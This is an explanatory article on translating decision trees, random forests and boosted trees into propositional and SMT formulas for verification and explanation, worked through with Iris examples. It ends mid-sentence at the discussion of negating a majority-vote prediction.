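# Converting decision trees and tree ensembles into logical formulae for verification and explanation

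## Decision trees, tree ensembles and logic solvers

A decision tree classifies inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests. Decision trees are one of the oldest forms of machine learning, and they remain common for data in tables, such as loan applications or medical records. Each test is a condition on the input, so a tree is equivalent to a set of if-then rules and can be converted exactly into a logical formula. Programs called solvers can then use the formula to prove that the model behaves as required on every possible input, or to find an input on which it does not. They can also identify the features that force a particular prediction. Most trees in practical use belong to groups called tree ensembles, which combine their members' outputs by voting or adding scores, so the formula must express this step too.

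### How a tree classifies an input

An input is a list of values, one for each feature. In the Iris data, a standard teaching dataset, the features are the length and width of a flower's sepals and petals in centimetres, and the classes are the species Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. Each internal node of a tree holds a split condition, such as "petal width ≤ 0.75". Classification starts at the root. At each internal node, it moves to the "yes" side if the input meets the condition and to the "no" side otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A path from the root to a leaf is a branch, and every input follows exactly one branch of each tree.

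A training algorithm picks the split conditions from labelled examples, usually from the top down, taking at each node the split that best separates the classes. The translation into logic starts from the finished tree, so the details of training matter little to it. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, give a forest of three small trees for the Iris data:

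| Tree | Condition at the root | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 | sepal width ≤ 2.75: yes Versicolor, no Setosa | petal width ≤ 1.55: yes Versicolor, no Virginica |
| T2 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa | petal length ≤ 4.75: yes Versicolor, no Virginica |
| T3 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | Setosa | petal width ≤ 1.65: yes Versicolor, no Virginica |

For a flower with sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, T1 outputs Versicolor because the sepal is too long for the root condition and the petal is narrow. T2 and T3 each output Setosa after a single test.

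### Forests and boosted trees

A single decision tree tends to be inaccurate if it is small and to overfit, or fit noise in its training data, if it is large. The usual remedy is to combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and often considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees therefore make partly different errors, some of which cancel out when the forest combines their predictions.

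Under a majority vote, each tree votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins. The flower above gets two votes for Setosa and one for Versicolor, so the forest predicts Setosa. Under a weighted vote, each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities over the trees. Leo Breiman's original random forest of 2001 used the majority vote. Forests in the Python library scikit-learn average probabilities instead, according to its guide *Ensembles*.

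The choice between majority and weighted voting can change the prediction. For a flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.0, petal length 4.0 and petal width 1.8, T1 outputs Setosa, T2 Versicolor and T3 Virginica. A majority vote is therefore tied, and breaking the tie by class order, as scikit-learn's separate voting classifier does, would give Setosa. In the weighted version, T1 gives Setosa probability 1, T2 gives Versicolor probability 1, and T3 gives Virginica 0.95 and Versicolor 0.05. Versicolor wins with a total of 1.05, against 1.00 for Setosa and 0.95 for Virginica. Scikit-learn's forests use the weighted version, so a majority-vote formula describes a different model.

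Boosted trees are the other main kind of ensemble. A boosting algorithm builds small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones leave. Their leaves hold scores, which may be negative, and the ensemble adds them up. If there are several classes, each has its own group of trees, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest sum. Izza and colleagues also show a boosted model for Iris, built with XGBoost, with two trees per class. For a flower with measurements 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the two Setosa trees contribute 0.42762 and 0.29522, a total of 0.72284. Versicolor totals −0.40355 and Virginica −0.41645, so the model predicts Setosa.

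XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes random forests and boosted trees as "really the same models", trained in different ways. Izza and colleagues formalize this with one scheme that covers all three voting rules. Every leaf has a class and a weight, and the ensemble adds up the weights for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. In a majority vote, every weight is 1. For a weighted vote, the scheme uses one copy of each tree per class, with that class's probabilities as the weights.

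### Why anyone would translate a transparent model

*Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) points out that decision trees' common reputation as transparent, or "white-box", models holds only for a single, short tree. In its counterexample, which uses a dataset of one million flights, the software trained a forest of 100 trees to reach an area under the curve of 0.76 (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance). Each tree had more than 32,000 branches, which makes over three million in total, too many for anyone to read.

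Reading the branches one at a time is not enough to understand a tree ensemble, because its prediction depends on which branches occur together. The three Iris trees have four, three and three branches, which makes 36 ways to choose one branch from each. For the flight forest, the count exceeds 10^450. Most of these combinations are contradictory, for example because they require a flight to be both early and late in the day, but finding the consistent ones requires a computer. Izza and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding that even a single tree's decisions look easy to explain but in general are not.

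A formula that is logically equivalent to a model gives the same output as the model for every possible input, so it can provide guarantees about the model. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP instead treat the model as a black box and fit a simpler statistical approximation to its behaviour. This is often convenient, but it does not guarantee anything about the model itself.

### Formulas and satisfiability

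Propositional logic builds formulas from variables that are either true or false. Let *a* stand for "sepal length ≤ 5.55", *b* for "sepal width ≤ 2.75" and *c* for "petal width ≤ 1.55", the three split conditions of T1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | a variable or its negation | ¬*a*: the sepal is longer than 5.55 |
| Conjunction (AND) | true if all its parts are true | *a* ∧ *b* |
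| Disjunction (OR) | true if at least one part is true | *a* ∨ *c* |
| Implication (if-then) | false only if the "if" part is true and the "then" part false | (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) → "T1 outputs Setosa" |
| Disjunctive normal form | an OR of ANDs of literals | (*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*) |
| Conjunctive normal form | an AND of ORs of literals | (¬*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (*a* ∨ *c*) |
| Satisfiable | true under at least one assignment of truth values | *a* ∧ ¬*b* is satisfiable, *a* ∧ ¬*a* is not |

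The two example normal forms are logically equivalent because both are true exactly when T1 outputs Versicolor. The OR of ANDs lists the branches that lead to Versicolor, with one AND per branch. The AND of ORs lists constraints that must all hold. If the sepal is short, it must also be narrow, and if the sepal is long, the petal must be narrow. Each of these ORs is called a clause.

Converting between the two forms can make a formula exponentially larger. The formula (*x*₁ ∧ *y*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*x*ₙ ∧ *y*ₙ) has *n* short parts, but multiplying it out into an equivalent AND of ORs gives 2ⁿ clauses, which is more than a million at *n* = 20. The standard way to avoid this is to introduce a new variable to stand for each part. The resulting formula grows only in proportion to the original and is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

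### What the solvers take in and return

A SAT solver takes a propositional formula, normally in conjunctive normal form, and returns either an assignment that makes the formula true or the answer "unsatisfiable". If it reaches a time limit first, it returns "unknown".

A SAT solver works with true/false variables and does not interpret the conditions they stand for. Given one variable for "petal width ≤ 0.75" and another for "petal width ≤ 1.65", it may return an assignment with the first true and the second false, which no flower can satisfy, unless the formula includes a clause that rules this out. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver has arithmetic built in, so it accepts numeric conditions directly and returns actual feature values, or "unsatisfiable". The "theories" are the rules for particular kinds of object, and arithmetic is one of them. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*,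 by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, catalogues the main ones for beginners.

A MaxSAT solver handles preferences as well as requirements. In the version that Izza and colleagues use, it takes hard clauses, which must hold, and weighted literals. It returns an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the true literals. Suppose the only hard clause is ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q*, with weight 3 on *p* and weight 2 on *q*. Since *p* and *q* cannot both be true, the solver makes *p* true and *q* false, for a total of 3. For tree ensembles, the leaf scores can serve as weights, and the solver then finds the highest lead that a rival class can reach.

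### Proving a property by searching for its failure

A solver looks for one assignment that satisfies a formula, but a guarantee must cover every assignment. A formula is true under every assignment exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so to prove that a property always holds, one uses the solver to search for a case in which it fails. *Propositional Logic*, a page from the guide to the SMT solver Z3, gives the example that if *p* implies *q* and *q* implies *r*, then *p* implies *r*. The negation keeps both implications and adds that *p* is true and *r* is false. But if *p* is true, then so is *q*, and hence *r*, so the negation is unsatisfiable and the original formula is always true.

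The same method works on the Iris forest under a majority vote. One can test whether the forest classifies every flower with petal width at most 0.75 as Setosa by giving the solver the forest's formula and two further constraints, "petal width ≤ 0.75" and "the winning class is not Setosa". The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many possible inputs in that range. This result can be checked by hand, because T2 and T3 both vote Setosa for these flowers and two votes out of three decide the class.

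The solver can also disprove a property, such as the claim that no flower with petal length at most 4.75 is classified as Virginica. It finds a solution, for instance sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.0, petal length 4.5 and petal width 1.8. T2 never outputs Virginica when petal length is at most 4.75, but T1 and T3 both vote Virginica for this flower and outvote it. The solution is a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the forest on those four numbers.

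A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, and completeness as something a tool may have to give up. An incomplete verifier can raise false alarms, which are warnings about properties that in fact hold. For example, a verifier that records which classes each Iris tree can output, but ignores whether those outputs can occur together, is sound but incomplete. For a flower with sepal length above 5.55, it would warn that the trees can give three different answers: Virginica from T1, Setosa from T2 and Versicolor from T3. This is a false alarm, because T2 and T3 have the same root condition, and whenever one outputs Setosa, so does the other.

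For computer programs in general, no fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete. Tree ensembles are much easier to verify because they contain no loops and only finitely many split conditions, so an exhaustive search must end, though it may take too long. Urban and Miné note that some tools are sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that uses real numbers instead of the actual program's rounded floating-point numbers. A proof about the formula therefore applies to the running model only to the extent that the two agree.

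Complexity theory describes how much time a search may need. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Whether some input breaks a given property of a tree ensemble is in NP, since the offending input is the certificate. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Whether the property holds for every input is in coNP, since a single counterexample proves that it does not. Explaining a prediction involves both classes. Izza and colleagues observe that checking whether certain feature values guarantee a forest's prediction is in coNP, and that checking whether the guarantee fails whichever one of them is dropped is in NP.

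Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP because every other problem in the class translates into it. No known algorithm is fast on all formulas, but modern solvers handle many practical formulas with millions of clauses because these are seldom as hard as the worst case.

### Decision diagrams

An alternative to searching a formula with a solver is to rewrite it as a graph from which the answers are easy to read, such as a binary decision diagram. This diagram resembles a decision tree, but its tests come in the same order on every path, and identical parts appear only once, so several paths can lead to the same node. Each path ends in true or false. Zhang and colleagues cite this resemblance as one reason tree ensembles suit logical analysis, since theorem provers and model checkers already use these diagrams widely.

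Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* represent whether T1, T2 and T3 vote for Setosa, and the condition is that at least two of them do. The top node of the binary decision diagram for this condition tests *x*, and each of its two edges leads to a separate node for *y*. If *x* and *y* are both true, the path ends in true, and if both are false, it ends in false. If they differ, the path leads to a single shared node for *z*, and the result is the value of *z*. The diagram has four test nodes, while a tree would need five because it would have to repeat the test of *z*. On larger formulas the saving can range from nothing to very large, depending on the formula and the order of the variables. Once the order is fixed and all redundant nodes are removed, logically equivalent formulas have exactly the same diagram, so two formulas can be checked for equivalence by comparing their diagrams.

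An algebraic decision diagram has the same structure, but its paths may end in any values, such as numbers or class names. If the question about *x*, *y* and *z* is how many votes Setosa receives, the paths end in 0, 1, 2 or 3.

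## Turning one tree into rules and a formula

To convert a decision tree into rules, a program follows each branch from the root to the leaf, starting with an empty list of conditions. At each internal node it adds the split condition if the branch takes the "yes" side, or the condition's negation if it takes the "no" side. At the leaf it joins the conditions with ANDs and attaches the leaf's output. The result is a decision rule, also called a branch formula. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues present this procedure in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Automated Reasoning*, the journal version of their 2021 paper, as two nested loops, one over the branches and one over the nodes on each branch.

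Tree T1 of the Iris forest has four branches, so it gives four rules. As before, *a* stands for "sepal length ≤ 5.55", *b* for "sepal width ≤ 2.75" and *c* for "petal width ≤ 1.55". The letter *y* stands for the tree's output.

| Rule | If | Then | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width ≤ 2.75 | Versicolor | (*a* ∧ *b*) → *y* = Versicolor |
| R2 | sepal length ≤ 5.55 and sepal width > 2.75 | Setosa | (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) → *y* = Setosa |
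| R3 | sepal length > 5.55 and petal width ≤ 1.55 | Versicolor | (¬*a* ∧ *c*) → *y* = Versicolor |
| R4 | sepal length > 5.55 and petal width > 1.55 | Virginica | (¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*) → *y* = Virginica |

The translation depends on which side of a branch means "yes" and which comparison sign the source model uses. Zhang and colleagues put the "yes" side on the right, while scikit-learn stores it on the left, and a translator who assumes the wrong side negates every condition. Scikit-learn's trees test "≤", so a sepal of exactly 5.55 cm takes the "yes" side. The XGBoost model for Iris tests "<", so a value equal to the threshold takes the "no" side.

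The rules are longer than the tree because they repeat the conditions near the root. T1 contains three conditions and its rules contain eight. Each tree in the flight forest has more than 32,000 branches, which must average about 15 or more conditions each, so the rules of one tree contain at least 480,000 conditions. They are tedious to read, but a computer can still process them.

### Exactly one rule applies to each input

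No input can satisfy two rules of the same tree, because the branches of any two rules split at some node, so one rule includes that node's condition and the other includes its negation. For example, R1 and R2 split at the sepal width test, and R1 and R3 split at the root.

Every input also satisfies at least one rule. At each node, the input either meets the condition or fails it, and because the tree is finite, it eventually reaches a leaf. It has then met every condition on the branch to that leaf, so it satisfies the corresponding rule. Exactly one rule therefore applies to each input, and that rule gives the same output as the leaf. The set of rules is thus logically equivalent to the tree.

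It also means that the order of the rules does not matter. Order does matter in a decision list, which is a chain of "if … else if … else" lines. T1 can be written as a list with only four conditions: if *a* ∧ *b* then Versicolor, else if *a* then Setosa, else if *c* then Versicolor, else Virginica. But each line applies only when the conditions of all earlier lines are false. Taken alone, "if sepal length ≤ 5.55 then Setosa" is false for a flower whose sepal is also narrow. The rules in the table are longer, but each remains true when read alone.

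Early work on extracting rules from trees did not aim for equivalence. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, used the training data to generalise each extracted rule and assess its reliability, then refined the collection as a whole. The final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on unseen cases. But rules that are more accurate than the tree must classify some cases differently, so they cannot be used to prove properties of the tree.

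Shortening a single rule can cause such a disagreement. Suppose someone shortens R3 to "if petal width ≤ 1.55 then Versicolor". A flower with sepal length 5.0, sepal width 3.0 and petal width 0.2 now satisfies both R2, which gives Setosa, and the shortened rule, which gives Versicolor. The rules are no longer mutually exclusive, so the set needs a way to resolve conflicts. Some conditions on a branch are redundant for a particular prediction, but finding them requires a logical check of the whole tree.

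### The formula for the whole tree

A solver needs one formula that links the input to the output. There are two correct ways to build it from the branches. The first is a conjunction of implications, which joins the rules of the table with ANDs:

((*a* ∧ *b*) → *y* = Versicolor) ∧ ((*a* ∧ ¬*b*) → *y* = Setosa) ∧ ((¬*a* ∧ *c*) → *y* = Versicolor) ∧ ((¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*) → *y* = Virginica)

The alternative is a disjunction of conjunctions, in which each branch contributes its conditions and its output together:

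(*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *y* = Versicolor) ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ *y* = Setosa) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c* ∧ *y* = Versicolor) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ ¬*c* ∧ *y* = Virginica)

For a flower with sepal length 5.0 and sepal width 3.0, *a* is true and *b* is false. In the conjunction of implications, R1, R3 and R4 have false "if" parts, so they are true whatever *y* is, while R2 requires *y* to be Setosa. In the disjunction of conjunctions, the parts for R1, R3 and R4 are false, and the part for R2 is true only if *y* is Setosa. By the same argument, both formulas are true for any input and any tree exactly when *y* is the tree's output.

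The argument relies on exactly one rule applying, and a faulty translation can break this. The two forms then go wrong in different ways:

| Fault in the rules | Conjunction of implications | Disjunction of conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules with different outputs apply to an input | no output is possible | both outputs are possible |
| No rule applies to an input | every output is possible | no output is possible |

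If the formula allows more than one output for an input, the solver can report a violation that does not occur in the tree. Running the tree on that input exposes the false alarm. Allowing no output is more dangerous, because no solution can then include that input. The solver misses any violation there and may certify a property that the tree does not have.

For a SAT solver, the conjunction of implications is more convenient because each implication is already a clause. With variables *S*, *E* and *V* for the outputs Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica, the four rules become ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* ∨ *E*, ¬*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *S*, *a* ∨ ¬*c* ∨ *E* and *a* ∨ *c* ∨ *V*. Three more clauses are needed to prevent any two outputs from being true together: ¬*S* ∨ ¬*E*, ¬*S* ∨ ¬*V* and ¬*E* ∨ ¬*V*. Without them, the solver could make *V* true for a flower whose rule requires only *S*. The rules cover every input, so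 no extra clause is needed to ensure that at least one output is true.

Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, use the conjunction of implications with numbers as outputs. They require the result of each test to equal the label on the edge that the branch follows, rather than negating a condition. This covers nodes with more than two children, where negating one answer would leave several branches possible. Sato and colleagues knew of no earlier work that encoded a tree ensemble as a formula and verified it with an SMT solver, although other researchers had done so for neural networks. However, Bride, Dong and colleagues had already proposed the idea in outline in 2018, in *Towards Dependable and Explainable Machine Learning Using Automated Reasoning*.

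### The formula for one class

Many questions concern a single class, such as when T1 outputs Versicolor. Setting *y* to Versicolor in the disjunction of conjunctions makes the Setosa and Virginica branches false, which leaves the familiar (*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*). So the formula for a class is the OR of the branches that lead to it, with the outputs left out. For Setosa it is *a* ∧ ¬*b*, and for Virginica ¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*. Bride and colleagues (2018) call such a formula the "decision formula" for the class.

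The negation is equally easy to write, because every input follows exactly one branch. "T1 does not output Versicolor" is therefore the OR of the remaining branches, (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*). For an arbitrary OR of ANDs, by contrast, a negation in the same form can be exponentially longer than the original.

Ruling out each of the remaining branches gives an equivalent AND of ORs, with one clause per excluded branch. A tree therefore gives both normal forms for each class, and neither form has more parts than the tree has leaves.

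This limits what a small tree can express. Every AND of ORs for (*x*₁ ∧ *y*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*x*ₙ ∧ *y*ₙ) needs at least 2ⁿ clauses, so a decision tree that computes this formula by testing one variable at a time must have at least 2ⁿ leaves that output "false". A forest can need far fewer leaves. In a proof about the difficulty of explaining forests, Izza and colleagues build one from a small tree for each AND in such a formula, plus *n* − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote "true". For *n* = 20, the forest has 39 trees. If any of the ANDs is true, "true" gets at least 20 votes and wins, and otherwise it gets only 19 and loses. The whole forest has 79 leaves, while a single tree needs at least 2²⁰. Merging an ensemble into one equivalent tree can therefore be impractical even when the ensemble is small, so it is better to keep a separate formula for each tree.

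### Joining implications with OR

The two correct forms are easy to mix up. Joining the implications with ORs instead of ANDs makes the formula true for every input and every output whenever the tree has at least two leaves. No input can satisfy the conditions of two branches, so at least one implication has a false "if" part. That implication is true, which makes the whole OR true. For a flower with a short sepal, R3 has a false "if" part, so the mistaken formula is true even when the output is Virginica, which T1 never gives for such a flower.

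| How each branch is written | Joined with AND | Joined with OR |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions → output | correct | always true |
| Conditions ∧ output | always false | correct |

The opposite mix-up produces the always-false formula, which is worse. This formula has no solutions, so a solver that searches it for a violation finds none and certifies every property.

The always-true formula appears in *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), a preprint about a tool that trains tree ensembles and reasons about them. The preprint defines a branch formula as an implication from the branch's conditions to the class with the largest share at the leaf, and the tree formula as the OR of the branch formulas. The 2018 paper on the same tool also joins branch formulas with ORs, but its branch formulas are conjunctions and all the branches in the OR lead to one class, so the result is correct.

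Taken literally, the printed formula would make Silas's verification module useless, though still sound. The module uses a solver to check whether the tree formula can be true while the user's requirement is false. If the tree formula is always true, the tree has no effect on the result. The solver can then pair any input with any output, so the module rejects every requirement that at least one such pair violates.

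The preprint's case study suggests that the software does not work this way. In it, a model predicts whether a used car at auction is a good buy, and is required never to recommend a particular car that its maker has recalled. The pair "recalled car, good buy" violates this requirement, so a check using the printed formula would reject every possible model. Yet Bride and colleagues report that a model retrained to respect the requirement passes the check. The error is therefore probably in the text, not the program.

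In later work, Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping group, avoid the problem by keeping a tree's rules as a set instead of joining them. They classify an input by finding the one rule it satisfies. This is enough for classification, but anyone who passes the rules to a solver still has to join them correctly.

### Numbers, categories and missing values

The procedure copies or negates whatever condition a node holds, so it works with any kind of condition. Silas uses this flexibility to let a node combine features by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, compare the results, and join several comparisons with logical operators. A node could test "petal length × petal width ≤ 2", which ordinary trees cannot do in one step. Such conditions are harder for the solver, because arithmetic with products of variables is much slower to solve than comparisons with constants.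 *Silas* (Bride, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the journal article that followed the preprint, presents this formal foundation as support for verifying models, training models that meet requirements by construction, and explaining predictions.

A deep branch often tests the same numeric feature several times, and a later simplification step can merge these tests into one interval.

A categorical feature, such as the colour of a car, takes one of a fixed set of values. Some trees test whether the value belongs to a subset, such as "colour is red or blue". Zhang and colleagues replace the negation of such a test with a test for membership in the complement, the set of all other permitted values. If the permitted colours are red, blue, white and black, the "no" side becomes "colour is white or black". This requires a complete list of the values. If the running model accepts a colour missing from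 the list, the formula does not cover it.

Other tools replace the feature with one true/false variable per value before training (one-hot encoding). As Izza and colleagues note, the formula must then require exactly one of these variables to be true, since otherwise the solver may return a car that is both red and blue, or has no colour. The simplest way to forbid two values at once is to add a clause for every pair of values. The largest categorical feature in the used-car data has 1,063 values, so this takes 564,453 clauses, although more compact encodings exist. The formula must also preserve the direction of each test. Scikit-learn treats the variable for "red" as a number, 0 or 1, and tests "red ≤ 0.5", so the "yes" side holds the cars that are not red.

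Sometimes the data represent categories by whole numbers, such as 0 for red, 1 for blue and 2 for white. The formula must then restrict the feature to those numbers. Otherwise, a solver that treats the feature as a real number may return a value such as 1.3, which corresponds to no colour.

Missing values are common, and they can leave an input that satisfies none of the rules. The used-car data have 149,271 missing values for 72,983 cars, about two per car. Programs often store a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of NaN with a threshold is false. If petal width is NaN, then "petal width ≤ 1.55" and "petal width > 1.55" are both false, so a long-sepalled flower satisfies neither R3 nor R4 as the table words them. The symbolic rules avoid this problem because ¬*c* is true whenever *c* is false, but the formula then sends the flower to the "no" side, and the model may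 not do the same.

XGBoost and recent versions of scikit-learn learn during training which side an input with a missing value should take at each node. Let *m* stand for "petal width is missing". If the model sends missing values to the "yes" side, the condition *c* becomes *m* ∨ *c*, and its negation is ¬*m* ∧ ¬*c*. If it sends them to the "no" side, the condition becomes ¬*m* ∧ *c*, and its negation is *m* ∨ ¬*c*. Either way, every input still takes exactly one side. Quinlan's later program C4.5 needs a different translation because it sends an input with a missing value down both sides and takes a weighted average of the class proportions at the leaves the input reaches.

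### Leaves that hold class counts

Training often leaves flowers of several species at the same leaf, which may then hold a count for each class instead of a single output. Zhang and colleagues attach all the counts to the rule by writing one equation per class and joining the equations with ANDs. In the weighted version of T1, the leaf for short, narrow sepals holds the proportions 0.307 for Setosa, 0.615 for Versicolor and 0.076 for Virginica, which fit a leaf with 4, 8 and 1 training flowers. With counts, R1 becomes (*a* ∧ *b*) → (*n*ₛ = 4 ∧ *n*ₑ = 8 ∧ *n*ᵥ = 1), where the three variables are the counts for Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. An exact formula should use the values stored in the model, because printed values are rounded and the three proportions here add up to only 0.998.

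A tree used on its own outputs the class with the highest count, so replacing the counts with that class does not change any prediction. The only complication is a tie, where the formula must follow the program's tie-breaking rule. Scikit-learn picks the tied class that comes first in its class order.

For a tree in an ensemble, the formula has to keep the class numbers at each leaf, and whether these are counts or proportions can change the predicted class. Suppose an input reaches a leaf with 30 Versicolor and 10 Virginica flowers in one tree, and a leaf with 1 Versicolor and 4 Virginica in another. Zhang and colleagues add up the counts, so the prediction is Versicolor, by 31 to 14. Scikit-learn's forests average the proportions, which gives 0.475 for Versicolor and 0.525 for Virginica, so the prediction is Virginica.

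## Encoding the combined vote of many trees

The rules of a forest's trees do not by themselves define a classifier, because the trees can disagree. Every input satisfies exactly one rule of each tree, so a flower satisfies three of the Iris forest's ten rules. For the first example flower (measurements 6.0, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2), T1 gives Versicolor, while T2 and T3 give Setosa. If all ten rules shared one output variable *y*, the formula would allow no output for this flower, and a solver could certify false properties of the forest.

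Each tree therefore needs its own output variable, and the formula needs another part that computes the forest's prediction from these outputs. Sato and colleagues write this part as a separate function, which averages the trees' outputs for a random forest and adds them for boosted trees. Izza and colleagues describe the trees in nearly the same way for every kind of ensemble and mainly change how the formula combines them.

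### Thresholds, intervals and boxes

The seven internal nodes of the Iris forest hold six different split conditions, because T2 and T3 have the same root. As before, *a* stands for "sepal length ≤ 5.55", *b* for "sepal width ≤ 2.75" and *c* for "petal width ≤ 1.55". The new conditions are *d* for "petal width ≤ 0.75", *e* for "petal width ≤ 1.65" and *f* for "petal length ≤ 4.75".

The encoding starts by sorting each feature's thresholds, which cut the feature's range into intervals. Petal width has three thresholds (0.75, 1.55 and 1.65) and therefore four intervals. The other three features have one threshold and two intervals each. Choosing one interval for each feature defines a box, so the forest has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 boxes.

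All flowers in a box satisfy the same split conditions, so they follow the same branch of every tree and receive the same prediction. For example, changing a petal width from 0.8 to 1.5 never changes this forest's prediction. A claim about infinitely many flowers can therefore be checked in 32 cases, few enough to write out. The table assumes a majority vote, with ties going to the class that comes first in the order Setosa, Versicolor, Virginica. A sepal is short if it is at most 5.55 cm long and narrow if it is at most 2.75 cm wide.

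| Petal width | Petal length | Short, narrow sepal | Short, wide sepal | Long sepal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.75 | any | Setosa | Setosa | Setosa |
| 0.75 to 1.55 | up to 4.75 | Versicolor | Versicolor | Versicolor |
| 0.75 to 1.55 | over 4.75 | Versicolor | Setosa (tie) | Versicolor |
| 1.55 to 1.65 | up to 4.75 | Versicolor | Versicolor | Versicolor |
| 1.55 to 1.65 | over 4.75 | Versicolor | Setosa (tie) | Virginica |
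| over 1.65 | up to 4.75 | Versicolor | Setosa (tie) | Virginica |
| over 1.65 | over 4.75 | Virginica | Virginica | Virginica |

Setosa wins in 11 boxes, Versicolor in 13 and Virginica in 8. (Some entries cover several boxes, since sepal width makes no difference when the sepal is long, and petal length makes none in the top row.)

This scikit-learn forest and the XGBoost model for Iris use different comparison signs, so a value equal to a threshold belongs to the interval below it in the forest and to the interval above it in the XGBoost model. The XGBoost model has four thresholds for petal length, one each for petal width and sepal width, and none for sepal length, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 boxes.

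Larger ensembles have too many boxes to list. With 20 features and ten thresholds for each, there are 11²⁰ boxes, or about 7 × 10²⁰. The encoding therefore describes the intervals and leaves the solver to search their combinations.

### Variables and constraints for the trees

Only four of the eight combinations of truth values for the petal width conditions *c*, *d* and *e* are possible. The ordering constraints *d* → *c* and *c* → *e* rule out the other four for a SAT solver. One implication for each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough, because *d* → *e* follows from these two.

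The next step is to name the intervals. For petal width, the names and their definitions are:

- *J*₁ ↔ *d* (up to 0.75)
- *J*₂ ↔ (¬*d* ∧ *c*) (0.75 to 1.55)
- *J*₃ ↔ (¬*c* ∧ *e*) (1.55 to 1.65)
- *J*₄ ↔ ¬*e* (over 1.65)

Izza and colleagues add the clause *J*₁ ∨ *J*₂ ∨ *J*₃ ∨ *J*₄, which already follows from the definitions. The names make it easy to fix a feature to a given value, for example by asserting *J*₁ when petal width is 0.2. A feature with a single threshold doesn't need these names, since its one condition and its negation already describe both intervals.

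A solution to the formula is a box, and choosing any value from each of its intervals gives a concrete input. This can fail if a feature takes only whole numbers. Scikit-learn normally places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values, so one node may have the threshold 3, from the values 2 and 4, and another 3.5, from the values 3 and 4. No whole number is greater than 3 and at most 3.5, so the formula must exclude that interval.

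The encoding then adds one variable for each leaf and makes it equivalent to the conditions on the leaf's branch. For example, the variable for the Virginica leaf of T1 is true exactly when ¬*a* ∧ ¬*c* is true. Another constraint requires exactly one leaf variable per tree to be true. The equivalences make this constraint redundant, but encodings with only one-way rules from the conditions to the leaf, such as the clauses for T1, need it.

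Trees that share a branch can use the same variable for it. T2 and T3 both have a leaf for petal width up to 0.75, so nine variables are enough for the forest's ten leaves. Izza and colleagues note that such repeated branches are common in XGBoost models. In the XGBoost model for Iris, both Setosa trees test only whether petal length is below 2.45. Their leaves merge into two, with a combined score of 0.72284 if it is and −0.41527 if it isn't.

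### Counting votes and breaking ties

For a majority vote, it does not matter which of its two Versicolor leaves an input reaches in T1. One variable per tree and class is therefore enough. Let *S*₁, *E*₁ and *V*₁ mean that T1 votes for Setosa, Versicolor or Virginica, and likewise for the other trees. The rules of T1 are those of the previous section with these variables as outputs, and the two new trees add six more:

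| Tree | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | *d* → *S*₂ | (¬*d* ∧ *f*) → *E*₂ | (¬*d* ∧ ¬*f*) → *V*₂ |
| T3 | *d* → *S*₃ | (¬*d* ∧ *e*) → *E*₃ | (¬*d* ∧ ¬*e*) → *V*₃ |

A constraint on how many variables in a set are true is a cardinality constraint. Versicolor gets more votes than Setosa if *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ > *S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃, counting true as 1 and false as 0. This compares two counts, but a small rearrangement turns it into a bound on one. The number of votes for Setosa is 3 minus the number of trees that do not vote for it, so the comparison becomes

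*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + ¬*S*₁ + ¬*S*₂ + ¬*S*₃ ≥ 4.

With *n* trees, the bound is *n* + 1, or *n* if a tie is enough for the rival to win. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) give ties to the class that comes first in the class order, so the bound is *n* + 1 for a rival that comes after the predicted class and *n* for a rival that comes before it. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) keeps the bound at *n* + 1 for every rival and adds a fixed extra bit to the left side, which has to be 1 exactly when a tie is enough for the rival to win.

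Verification and explanation both need the negation of a prediction, and this is easy to get wrong. Setosa comes first, so it loses only if some rival gets strictly more votes. With three trees, that happens exactly when Versicolor has at least two votes or Virginica has at least two:

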